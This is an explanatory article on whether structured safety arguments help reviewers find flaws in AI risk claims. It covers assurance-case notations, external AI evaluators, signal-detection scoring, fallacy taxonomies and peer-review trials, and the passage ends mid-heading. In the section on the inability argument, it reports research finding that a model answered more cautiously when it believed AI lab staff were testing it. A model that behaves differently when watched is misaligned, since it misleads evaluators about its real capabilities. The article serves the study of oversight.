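# Do Structured Safety Arguments Help Reviewers Catch Flaws in AI Risk Claims?

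## What is a structured safety argument, and what would count as helping its reviewer?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In Britain, makers of new defence, nuclear and rail systems need one before the authorities will approve the system. AI companies and government researchers took up the idea around 2024. A reviewer, who is someone other than the author, reads the argument and decides whether it holds. The argument is set out in boxes and numbered claims partly in the hope that this makes flaws easier to catch. That hope is reasonable, but only experiments can test it, and their results are hard to interpret without knowing what the formats are and what would make a review better.

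Safety cases are a type of assurance case, which can also argue that a system is secure or reliable. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, defines an assurance case as a "reasoned and compelling argument", supported by evidence, that a system will work as intended in a specific use and setting.

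The explicit argument is the new part of a safety case. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, contrasted it with DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft. These list 71 objectives for the most critical software but don't explicitly say why meeting them is enough. Confidence in them rests instead on experience. By Rushby's account, investigators had traced no serious aircraft incident to faulty software, not counting faulty requirements. A new kind of system has no such record, so its makers have to spell out the reasoning. Rushby also stressed that this reasoning is inductive. Each step should give strong grounds for its claim, but none amounts to proof, so a reviewer can't check a safety case the way one checks algebra.

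### Origins

Safety cases began in the nuclear industry. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins) traces them to the 1950s, while *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction in Britain to 1965. The offshore oil industry adopted them after explosions on the North Sea platform Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation, and regulations of 1992 made this compulsory.

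The diagrams came later, in the 1990s, when Tim Kelly and John McDermid at the University of York, and Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield at the consultancy Adelard, worked out how to make the argument itself explicit. Their research drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who had proposed in 1958 that an everyday argument has more parts than premises and a conclusion. A speaker offers data in support of a claim, and a warrant, often unspoken, justifies the step from the data to the claim. A rebuttal names circumstances in which the warrant would fail. Rushby regrets Toulmin's influence because the model doesn't separate the form of an argument from its subject matter, as logic does. The warrant is still a useful idea for a reviewer, as the example below should show.

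AI safety cases are narrower than the engineering safety cases they are based on. Feakins and colleagues criticize the AI cases for mostly defending a decision to deploy a finished system, whereas safety engineers develop a case from the start of design and maintain it until the system goes out of service.

### One argument, written two ways

Suppose a developer wants to release a model, M, and argues that it is safe because it can't cause the harm in question. In prose, this inability argument might run like this.

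> Releasing M creates no appreciable risk that M will break into a company's network without human help. Such a break-in takes several skills, including finding a flaw in the target's software, writing code to exploit it and moving through the network unnoticed. We gave M 40 test tasks that together require all of these skills, and M completed three. Since M lacks the ability to break into a network unaided, it will not do so after release.

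Here is the same argument as a tree of claims.

- Claim 1: Releasing M creates no appreciable risk that M will break into a company's network without human help.
  - Argument from claim 2 to claim 1: A model will not do what it lacks the ability to do.
  - Claim 2: M lacks the ability to break into a network without human help.
    - Argument from claims 3 and 4 to claim 2: Low test scores show that the model lacks the ability.
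    - Claim 3: The 40 tasks call for every skill that a break-in requires.
      - Evidence: a table in which security staff matched tasks to skills.
    - Claim 4: M completed three of the 40 tasks.
      - Evidence: the test logs.

The weak step is inferring inability from low scores. A model can score low because the testers wrote poor prompts, gave it too few attempts or withheld tools that a real user would supply. It can also behave differently when it is being tested. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, by Krywko, describes work from August 2026 in which researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied whom the model believed it was talking to. The model tended to answer more cautiously when it believed it was talking to AI lab employees. The effects were small on average, but lab employees are the people who run this sort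 of test. To repair the argument, the developer would need to add the claim that the testers drew out the best performance M is capable of, with evidence for it.

In the prose version, the step has no sentence of its own. It is only implied by the word "since", which presents M's inability as already settled. The tree gives the step its own line, "low test scores show that the model lacks the ability", so a reviewer can single it out. But nothing about the line prompts the reviewer to doubt it, and a reviewer in a hurry may well accept it.

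The tree roughly follows Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), the notation from Adelard, which links each claim to its evidence through a stated argument step. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from York, has much the same content but calls claims "goals", reasoning steps "strategies", and references to evidence "solutions". Its context boxes specify what the words refer to, such as which hazards count as "all identified hazards". Rushby found that the two notations differ mainly in the shapes of the boxes and the direction of the arrows, but also that CAE puts more emphasis on justifying each step and GSN on the overall structure.

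The difference in emphasis can affect whether the weak step is written out. The SCSC standard says that writing out a strategy "can be useful", so a GSN author could draw the inability goal, put the test results beneath it and leave out the reasoning that connects them. Authors who use CAE skip steps too. Feakins and colleagues point to a published CAE framework for AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between.

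Argument maps, which are less formal than GSN diagrams, are often used to teach critical thinking. Boxes hold statements, and lines show which statements support or oppose others. An argument map has a clear place for objections, whereas the basic GSN elements record only the author's own support for the goal. Here, "structured format" means any layout that explicitly shows claims, evidence and the links between them, including tables and numbered text as well as diagrams.

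### Who reviews AI risk claims

A company's own staff are the first to check its claims about its models. Outside evaluators come next, and their access varies a great deal. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had access to the participating companies' most capable internal models and a range of non-public information. The companies decided which of that information METR could disclose. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published sixteen days later, the evaluators had a private version of the report and extensive other data.

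Anthropic and OpenAI both began to bring outside evaluators into their companies in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) call the access narrow because no assessor can read the internal Slack, and at least one must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee who is not on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that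 assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Governments have a smaller formal role. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes as well as private testers. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), a US framework of June 2026 offers national security agencies early access to the models most capable in cybersecurity, but companies take part voluntarily and the agencies cannot block a release.

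The newest reviewers are external auditors with a formal mandate. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for technical safety controls should follow by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish any work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026).

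These auditors may not have a structured argument to review. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they will "monitor model safety", and none of the dated commitments mentions a safety case. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of outsiders "evaluating safety cases" is premature because AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. Anthropic also conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

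### Layout, procedure and training

Suppose one of the new auditors receives a GSN diagram, a checklist for working through it, and a two-day course on how safety arguments go wrong. The auditor finds twice as many flaws as a colleague who had a prose report and no help. The diagram may not explain the difference, because the checklist would also work on numbered prose and the auditor could apply the course's lessons to any document.

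The SCSC standard's definition of GSN is normative, which means that a diagram has to follow it to count as GSN. The standard also describes a staged process for reviewing arguments, but only as guidance. So a company can produce a correct GSN diagram that nobody reviews in the recommended way.

To separate the effects of format, training and instructions, a researcher has to vary one and hold the others constant, for example by presenting the same argument as prose and as a tree to people with the same training and instructions. Testing every combination, with two versions of each factor, would take eight groups of reviewers. Time and access also have to be held constant. If METR's November reviewers noticed things that Jurkovic and colleagues could not have noticed in October, the extra data would be the natural explanation, regardless of the report's layout.

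The two versions of the argument about model M are not quite the same, because the tree of claims includes a sentence about low test scores that the prose lacks. If reviewers of the tree catch the weak step more often, the extra sentence may be the cause, and prose with that sentence added might work just as well. That result would still favour structured formats, since they push authors to write such sentences down. But the benefit would then come from how the format changes what authors write, so redrawing a finished report as a diagram would not provide it.

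The distinction matters in practice because different people are responsible for each remedy. Companies can change a layout, and whoever commissions a review can prescribe a procedure. Training takes time from experts who, according to Krywko, are already hard to find.

### Scoring a reviewer

A review's verdict doesn't show whether the reviewer found flaws, because a reviewer can accept the conclusion and still find fault with a step. For example, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In a study of flaw-finding, it is therefore better to score reviewers' judgments of individual steps, which requires knowing which steps are bad. Researchers usually ensure this by planting errors on purpose, called seeded flaws.

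Take a document with 20 steps, 10 of them flawed and 10 sound. Two reviewers mark the steps they consider flawed.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed steps flagged (of 10) | 7 | 5 |
| Sound steps flagged (of 10) | 6 | 1 |
| Hit rate | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| d′ | 0.27 | 1.28 |

The hit rate is the share of real flaws that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound steps that the reviewer flags. A has the higher hit rate, but A flags 13 of the 20 steps, seven of them flawed and six sound. Flagging 13 steps at random would catch 6.5 flaws on average, almost as many as A caught.

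Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks such as spotting a tumour on a scan, gives a way to separate a reviewer's eye from the reviewer's readiness to complain. Picture each step as arousing some amount of suspicion. Flawed steps arouse more on average, but the two bell curves overlap, and the reviewer flags whatever passes a personal threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

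$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For A, z(0.7) is about 0.52 and z(0.6) is about 0.25, so d′ is about 0.27. For B, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is about −1.28, so d′ is about 1.28. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell flawed steps from sound ones.

What B's higher score buys becomes visible if the two adopt the same threshold. Suppose B relaxed and put up with six false alarms, as A does. With d′ unchanged, B would be expected to find about 9.4 of the 10 flaws. If A became as strict as B and allowed only one false alarm, A would find about 1.6. (This assumes that the two bell curves have the same width, which real data may not respect.)

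As things stand, a regulator who thinks a missed flaw is more than two and a half times as bad as a false alarm should still prefer A's list, which matters in safety work. But it is easy to ask B to flag more, and telling A to be stricter or more lenient won't raise A's d′. False alarms also accumulate in long documents where flaws are rare. Given 100 steps, two of them flawed, A would flag about 60 steps and catch one or two of the flaws, while B would flag about 11 and catch one.

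A study that reports only how many seeded flaws reviewers found cannot show that a format improved their judgement, because the format may just have made them suspicious of everything. Sample size also matters. With only 20 steps, the gap of about 1.0 between A and B has a standard error of roughly 0.9, so it could easily be due to chance. Researchers need many reviewers or many documents before they can conclude much from such a difference.

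Calibration and agreement between reviewers are also worth measuring. A reviewer is well calibrated if, of the steps they give an 80 per cent chance of being flawed, about 80 per cent are flawed. Calibration alone isn't enough, because with half of the 20 steps flawed, a reviewer who gave every step a 50 per cent chance would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find the flaws. Agreement matters because whether a company passes should not depend on who happened to read its report. Suppose A flags every step that B flags, and they make the same call on 13 of the 20 steps. Two people flagging at random at the same rates would agree on about nine. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore about 0.38. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, as when both accept the step from low test scores to inability.

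### Why confidence and approval do not count

Confidence is much easier to measure than detection, and a questionnaire will do it in five minutes. Suppose that reviewers of prose feel 70 per cent sure of their calls and get 70 per cent of them right. Given a diagram, they feel 90 per cent sure and still get 70 per cent right. They would sincerely report that the diagram helped. In fact they find no more than before, and they now sign off on their mistakes with greater assurance. Nor can they correct the impression by looking inward, because a reviewer who never noticed a gap in an argument has no memory of having missed it. A clear layout may even add to the problem, if readers take the ease of following an argument for a sign that it is sound. (Critics of safety cases have a related worry about confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence in favour of what one already believes.)

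Liking a format is even weaker evidence. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners are often positive about safety cases, but the main earlier study of the effectiveness of safety cases relied on existing literature and on interviews in which people reported their own experience. Habli and colleagues reason that, at worst, such approval shows only that producing safety cases makes engineers think they are valuable. People could also like a format because it makes a long report easier to navigate or a meeting easier to run. Those are real benefits, but safety cases cost money that could go to other safety work, and a company that pays for one to catch bad reasoning needs to know whether it works for that purpose.

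## Which flaws do safety arguments contain, and how many do reviewers find?

How much a structured format could help depends on which flaws real safety arguments contain and how many of them reviewers already catch without it. A layout that exposes missing links in an argument helps little if authors rarely leave links out. The evidence on both points is old and fairly thin, and comes mainly from one small study of published safety cases and from trials in which researchers sent medical reviewers papers with flaws inserted on purpose.

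### Three real safety cases

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, suspected that faulty reasoning was common in safety cases and looked for it. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and picked three that a reader without specialist knowledge could follow. The first supported a plan by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, to let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them. The second, also for EUROCONTROL, was meant to show that its members' whole airspace would be safe under a single authority. The third was for a radioactive waste store in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland, and included the claim that the clay would be stable enough for at least ten million years.

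Two of the researchers read each case separately and noted where the reasoning looked wrong. They then compared notes and decided which comments pointed to real fallacies. They judged only the reasoning, not whether the airspace or the waste store was safe. The two EUROCONTROL cases were preliminary, and the researchers read only their GSN diagrams, which were nine and two pages long. The waste case was 22 pages of bulleted prose.

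Added up over the three cases, their counts look like this.

| Kind of flaw | Reader A | Reader B | Found by both | Distinct flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reasons: the support does not bear on the claim | 5 | 15 | 4 | 16 |
| Misuse of language: ambiguous or misleading wording | 4 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Omission of key evidence | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Red herring: irrelevant material that distracts | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
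| Hasty generalisation: too few cases for the claim | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong conclusion: the support fits some other claim | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Composition: safe parts, therefore a safe whole | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

The table leaves out one passage in the waste case that Reader A flagged but the pair later accepted as sound. The software safety researcher Patrick Graydon later tallied the same study in *Formal Assurance Arguments* and got the same seven totals.

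The vertical-separation case has a good example of wrong reasons. One goal is the claim that there is enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training is valid. Only one of the four premises beneath it concerns validity. The other three are claims that someone has specified various aspects of the training, which could be true even if the training were useless.

Fifteen of the 16 flaws in the top row (wrong reasons) are the same inference, repeated in the vertical-separation case. Reader B flagged it every time, while Reader A flagged it a few times and then chose to ignore it. That difference reflects how they recorded flaws more than how well they spotted them. If the repeated inference counts as one flaw, the total falls from 45 to 31. Reader A found 24 of these and Reader B found 12, including five that both found. The number of wrong reasons then falls to two, and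 misuse of language becomes the most common problem, with ten flaws.

By any count, the two readers mostly found different flaws. In the vertical-separation case, each marked two passages as ambiguous, with none in common. Reader A, who had more training in logic, also noticed more kinds of flaw. Greenwell and colleagues had used two readers to get a fuller list, not to measure agreement, but they considered the disparity significant.

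Of the 45 flaws, 43 came from 11 pages of diagrams and only two from 22 pages of prose. The diagrams may have made flaws easier to see, as the tree did for the step from low scores to inability in the argument about model M. But both readers also found the waste case, the one written in prose, the most convincing of the three, so it may have had fewer flaws. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the cases differ in author and subject as well as layout. The vertical-separation case existed both as prose and as a diagram, so having a second pair of readers review the prose version would have provided a first small test of layout.

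### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Nobody knows how many flaws those three safety cases contain. If two readers work separately, the overlap between the flaws they find gives a way to estimate the total. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many in the next catch have marks.

Suppose Ana finds 12 flaws in a document and Ben finds 10, and six flaws are on both lists. Ben's list serves as a sample of the flaws that exist. Ana found six of Ben's 10, so she seems to catch about 60 per cent. If her 12 flaws are 60 per cent of the total, the total is 20. In general, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the number each reader found and $m$ for the number both found,

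$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

Between them Ana and Ben found 16 different flaws, so about four remain.

The same calculation for Greenwell's readers gives 27 × 26 / 8, or about 88 flaws, which would mean they missed 43. Counting the recurring inference only once gives 24 × 12 / 5, or about 58 flaws, of which they would have missed 27. By either estimate, the pair found roughly half the flaws. On the second count, Reader A caught about 42 per cent and Reader B about 21 per cent.

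These figures are very rough. The overlap is only five flaws, so one more shared flaw would lower the estimate to 48, and one fewer would raise it to 72. The formula also assumes that the readers are independent, meaning that Ana is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not Ben found it. That is rarely quite true, because some flaws are obvious to everybody and others to nobody. When readers share blind spots, the formula underestimates how many flaws are left. If Ana and Ben's document had ten more flaws too subtle for either of them to notice, the formula would still give 20.

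Greenwell's two readers probably shared some blind spots, which would make the estimate of total flaws too low. Both used the philosophers' lists of fallacies and neither needed to know much about air traffic, so both could have missed a mistaken engineering assumption. Other errors push the estimate up. If a reader flags sound passages, these false alarms lengthen that reader's list without adding to the overlap, which raises the estimated number of undiscovered flaws. The estimate is also too high when readers specialise, with one checking the statistics and the other the wording, because they find fewer of the same flaws than they would by chance.

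The calculation still takes an auditor little effort and is worth doing. If two reviewers submit long lists of flaws with almost no overlap, a third reviewer would probably find more.

### Flaws of form and flaws of meaning

Graydon wrote about proposals to translate assurance arguments into symbolic logic so that a computer could check them. Whether that would help depends on the kind of mistakes people make. A formal fallacy is a flaw in an argument's structure, and it can still be seen when meaningless symbols replace all the terms. An informal fallacy depends on what the words mean or on facts about the world, so checking the structure won't reveal it.

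The inability argument about M can go wrong in either way. Suppose the developer had reasoned: "If M lacks the ability to break into a network, it will score low. M scored low. So M lacks the ability." This has the form "if P then Q; Q; therefore P", which logicians call affirming the consequent. It is invalid whatever P and Q stand for, and a proof checker would reject it. But the developer can easily repair the form by starting from the rule that low scores show a lack of ability. The conclusion then follows, and the checker accepts it. The doubt about poor prompts and withheld tools is as serious as before, but it is now a doubt about a premise, and only someone who knows about testing models will find it.

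Graydon's own example is a fictional Desert Bank, described in Prolog, a programming language that draws conclusions from stated rules. The premises are that Desert Bank is a bank, that banks are next to rivers, and that any particular bank is next to whatever banks are next to. Prolog derives that Desert Bank is next to a river. The deduction is valid and each premise is true in some sense of "bank", but the word changes meaning between premises. This fallacy is called equivocation, and Aristotle had already identified it.

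Readers notice at once when a three-line argument uses a word in two senses. This is harder to notice when the two uses are forty boxes apart and the word is one like "ability". The tree of claims about M uses "ability" in two senses. The claim that "a model will not do what it lacks the ability to do" is plausible only if ability covers anything the model could do with good tools and a determined user. The test logs record ability in a weaker sense: what M managed on 40 tasks on the day of the test.

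By Graydon's reading, none of the seven kinds of flaw in Greenwell's study is strictly formal. The readers had every opportunity to report formal fallacies, since they took their descriptions from a textbook that includes them. That is a problem for anyone who hopes that software will check safety arguments, and Graydon found no substantial evidence of a benefit in the twenty papers he surveyed. (How often human reviewers miss formal fallacies is also unknown, and he sketched experiments to find out.)

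A diagram still exposes gaps in an argument's form, such as a claim with no support or an unstated inference. It can also help with some informal flaws. Wrong reasons, red herrings and wrong conclusions are all mismatches between a claim and its support, and a diagram puts the two side by side. Reviewers still have to read the boxes and think about them, but the comparison is easy to make. These mismatches account for 24 of the 45 flaws, or 10 of the 31 if the recurring inference is counted only once.

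The other 21 flaws are ambiguous wording, missing evidence, hasty generalisation and composition. It is harder to see how a layout would help reviewers find these. A diagram has no empty box where the author forgot something. The waste store argument, for example, includes a description of how a panel of experts chose which scenarios to analyse, but not of which scenarios the panel considered and left out. A reader has to know what a good answer would contain to notice that omission. Omissions also seem to be hard for AI reviewers to find. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, and the seven that every AI reviewer missed were all deletions.

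Composition flaws may be an exception. The argument in the whole-airspace case went region by region and didn't mention what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. Both readers caught this, and it is the only kind of flaw on which they fully agreed. A tree that splits a system into parts can at least prompt reviewers to ask what happens between the parts.

All of these counts cover only flaws that two people noticed, mostly while reading GSN. If diagrams make ambiguity or omission harder to see, the table undercounts those flaws.

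### Lists of things to look for

One response is to give reviewers a list of fallacies to check for. Greenwell and colleagues reduced five general catalogues of fallacies, the longest with 107 entries, to 33 that could plausibly appear in a safety argument. They sorted these by the type of argument they occur in. A reviewer reading a statistical argument can turn to the mathematical fallacies and check for a small or unrepresentative sample, even without already suspecting a flaw.

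Their choices about what to leave out are questionable. They dropped hasty generalisation, which they had found four times, because its definition was so broad that it covered most of the other entries. They also dropped tricks that depend on deliberate deception, assuming that safety arguments contain none, but an auditor of a company's claims about its own product can't assume this.

A newer list, in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), covers much more than errors in logic. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues collected defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. They searched twenty years of literature and found surprisingly little, because many papers presented parts of an assurance case without mentioning any defeaters. Their final set was six safety arguments from ten papers, including their own work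 on small drones. A typical claim is that a drone's battery has enough charge to complete the flight, and a typical defeater is "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated".

They sorted the defeaters into seven categories:

- logical fallacies, such as concluding that a drone will receive a signal in the air because it does so on the ground
- contextual defeaters, where conditions in use differ from those the author assumed, as when a strong wind drains the battery
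- doubts about the validity of evidence, such as wind tests that left out turbulence
- missing, wrong, vague or outdated requirements
- structural weaknesses in the system's design, such as a transmitter with no backup
- adversarial defeaters, such as somebody jamming the radio
- uncertainty, including hazards that nobody has thought of yet

Only the logical fallacies are faults of reasoning in the narrow sense. Most of the other flaws depend on facts about the drone, its tests or its surroundings, which a reviewer with only the document may be unable to discover. The same is true of M. A user could give it better tools after release, which is a contextual defeater. The testers could also have written poor prompts, which is a doubt about evidence, and an auditor would have to see the prompts to confirm it. A well-drawn tree might help the auditor work out what to ask for, but the auditor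 would still need to be given access to it.

The taxonomy lists kinds of doubt but doesn't show how common each is, and six arguments would be too few to show that. The categories overlap, and Gohar and colleagues warn that a fixed list could make analysts less inventive about new risks. They also divide logical fallacies into relevance, acceptability and sufficiency. Greenwell and colleagues had tried that scheme and abandoned it, partly because reviewers have to know what is wrong with an argument before they know which heading to look under. Neither paper reports whether its list helps anyone find more flaws. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials with students and engineers, and Gohar and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

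### What medical reviewers catch

Safety engineers have no good figure for how many flaws an unaided reviewer finds, so the nearest benchmark comes from medicine. Since at least the 1990s, medical journals have sent their reviewers papers with deliberately added flaws. Researchers running these tests know which flaws they added, so they don't have to estimate the total.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, put eight weaknesses into one paper. The 221 reviewers found two on average. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a difference. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that 16 per cent of the reviewers found none, and *The Peer Review Process*, a review of the literature, reports that no one found more than five.

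*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes another trial, in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68 per cent failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions. That last error is probably the most similar to a bad step in a safety argument, because reviewers had both the evidence and the claim in front of them.

The largest trial, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), used 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 errors in three papers that each contained nine major ones. Individual reviewers varied a lot, and *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the paper with the lowest average. Reviewers were best at spotting biased randomisation, a standard check in medical trials, and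 particularly bad at spotting errors about the context of the study.

So an unaided expert finds roughly a quarter to a third of serious planted errors. This figure may be a little low, since some reviewers probably stopped writing once they had enough to reject the paper. It is close to what the overlap estimate implies for Greenwell's two readers, but both numbers are rough and the match may be luck. I expect flaws in AI safety arguments to be harder to find, because these arguments don't yet follow a familiar pattern with familiar failings, as medical trials do.

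Adding reviewers should catch more flaws. If each one finds 30 per cent of the flaws independently of the others, two will find 51 per cent between them and five will find 83 per cent. Real reviewers would find fewer because they tend to notice the same flaws. For example, biased randomisation was the most frequently detected error in all three *BMJ* papers.

Training helped less than the reviewers expected. In the same *BMJ* trial, reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-taught package and a control group got neither. On the next paper, the self-taught group caught 3.14 of the nine major errors and the workshop group 2.96, about one more per reviewer than the control group's 2.13. On another paper about six months later, the scores were 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71, and the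 differences were no longer statistically significant after the usual adjustments. About four in five of the trained reviewers had predicted that their reviews would improve.

On the paper that followed the training, 92 per cent of the self-taught group and 84 per cent of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76 per cent of the controls. Rejection was the right recommendation for papers this bad, but the researchers didn't count false alarms, so even this early gain may have come from reviewers being readier to complain rather than judging better.

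Later work has not changed these findings much. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a systematic review of ten randomised trials, reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors out of nine and untrained reviewers found 2.7, and rates the certainty of this evidence as low. These figures come from a single trial of 418 reviewers and match the results for the last paper in the *BMJ* trial so closely that they are almost certainly the same data. Cochrane's analysis estimates the difference at 0.2 to 0.9 errors, so a small benefit may have lasted after all.

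Two newer trials, described in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, tested a change of procedure instead. Journals emailed reviewers a short list of important items that authors often report badly and asked them to check each one. Across 421 manuscripts, according to Cochrane, the share of items that authors reported adequately rose by only two percentage points, which could easily be chance. The trials measured how complete the articles were, not how many flaws reviewers found, so they are only indirect evidence about checklists for arguments.

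Reviewers also catch fewer flaws when they like the conclusion. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), from the European Association of Science Editors, summarises a trial in which Emerson and colleagues gave 210 reviewers one of two versions of a paper. The versions differed only in whether the treatment appeared to work. Reviewers found more errors in the version with no effect, and gave the identical methods higher marks in the version with a positive result.

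## Does argument mapping make people better at judging arguments?

The workshop for *BMJ* reviewers lasted a day and helped only a little. University courses in argument mapping last for weeks or months, so they have a better chance of changing how people reason.

Supporters of argument mapping claim that people who practise drawing maps in a course reason better afterwards, even without a map in front of them. They also claim that readers judge an argument better from a map than from prose with the same content. A company that turns its safety report into a diagram is relying on the second claim, since its reviewers may never have drawn a map, but most of the research is about courses.

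### What students practise

In a typical exercise, a student reads a short passage and maps its argument. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) reports that this can be surprisingly hard even for philosophers. The student has to decide which statements support the conclusion on their own and which support it only in combination. Students in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) were taught to bracket together claims that need each other and to draw a dashed border around any premise that the argument requires but its author left unstated.

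A student mapping the prose argument about model M would have to write its missing premise, "low test scores show that the model lacks the ability", in a dashed box. That premise is the argument's weak step. It's plausible that mapping trains people to find flaws, because someone who has supplied dozens of missing premises may start to notice when ordinary prose leaves one out.

Researchers usually test this with multiple-choice questions on critical thinking. To compare results from different tests, they convert each one to an effect size:

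$$\text{effect size} = \frac{\text{average with the course} - \text{average without it}}{\text{standard deviation of scores}}$$

If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a course raises the average by 1.5 points, the effect size is 0.30. An average student who took the course would then score higher than about 62 per cent of students who didn't.

An effect of 0.30 is also about average for critical-thinking teaching of any kind. *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (Abrami et al., 2015) reports that average across 341 effect sizes, all from true experiments, which assign students to groups at random, or quasi-experiments, which compare groups formed in some other way. A mapping course therefore needs to do better than 0.30 before any of its effect can be credited to the maps.

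### Large gains without a control group

The most quoted result comes from the University of Melbourne, where van Gelder and colleagues built a course around intensive mapping practice with purpose-made software. Students took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test at the start and end of the course, and their scores rose by about 20 per cent, an effect size of about 0.87. The better of each student's two results counted for 5 per cent of their mark, so that they would take both tests seriously.

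The study had no control group, so some of the gain may come from a semester at university, from taking any course on critical thinking, or from having seen a similar test before. *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?*, a 2016 meta-analysis, found that critical thinking improves substantially over a normal college experience.

Van Gelder acknowledged the problem and tried to get around it by pooling 26 before-and-after studies of one-semester mapping courses, many of them unpublished. The average effect was about 0.7, and about 0.85 in the 15 studies where students did the most mapping. Van Gelder then subtracted 0.11, an estimate of what students gain from a semester of university anyway, and concluded that mapping adds about 0.6. An earlier review by Abrami's group had found an average effect of 0.34 for other college-level critical-thinking courses, so mapping looked much better.

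That comparison makes mapping look better than it should, because before-and-after studies tend to report larger effects than controlled ones. *Critical thinking as an instructional goal*, Clearing House Unterricht's summary of the 2015 meta-analysis from the Technical University of Munich, gives an average effect of 0.39 for studies that only tested one group before and after, and 0.30 for true experiments. Van Gelder's 0.7 should be compared with the 0.39.

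Mapping is still ahead by 0.3, but good teaching might account for most of that. The courses van Gelder classed as high-intensity had more maps, but they also had plenty of homework and instructors skilled at mapping. In the 2015 meta-analysis, courses that combined discussion, applied problems and mentoring averaged 0.57 over 19 studies, and that category didn't require the use of maps.

The measured gain also depends on the test. Cullen and colleagues criticise the California test because its two forms share identical or barely altered questions, so students can score higher the second time by remembering questions rather than reasoning better. They also cite recent mapping studies in which students took both this test and logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The effects on the LSAT questions were a third as large. If the same ratio applied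 to van Gelder's pooled figure, it would fall from 0.7 to less than 0.25.

### The same course taught with outlines

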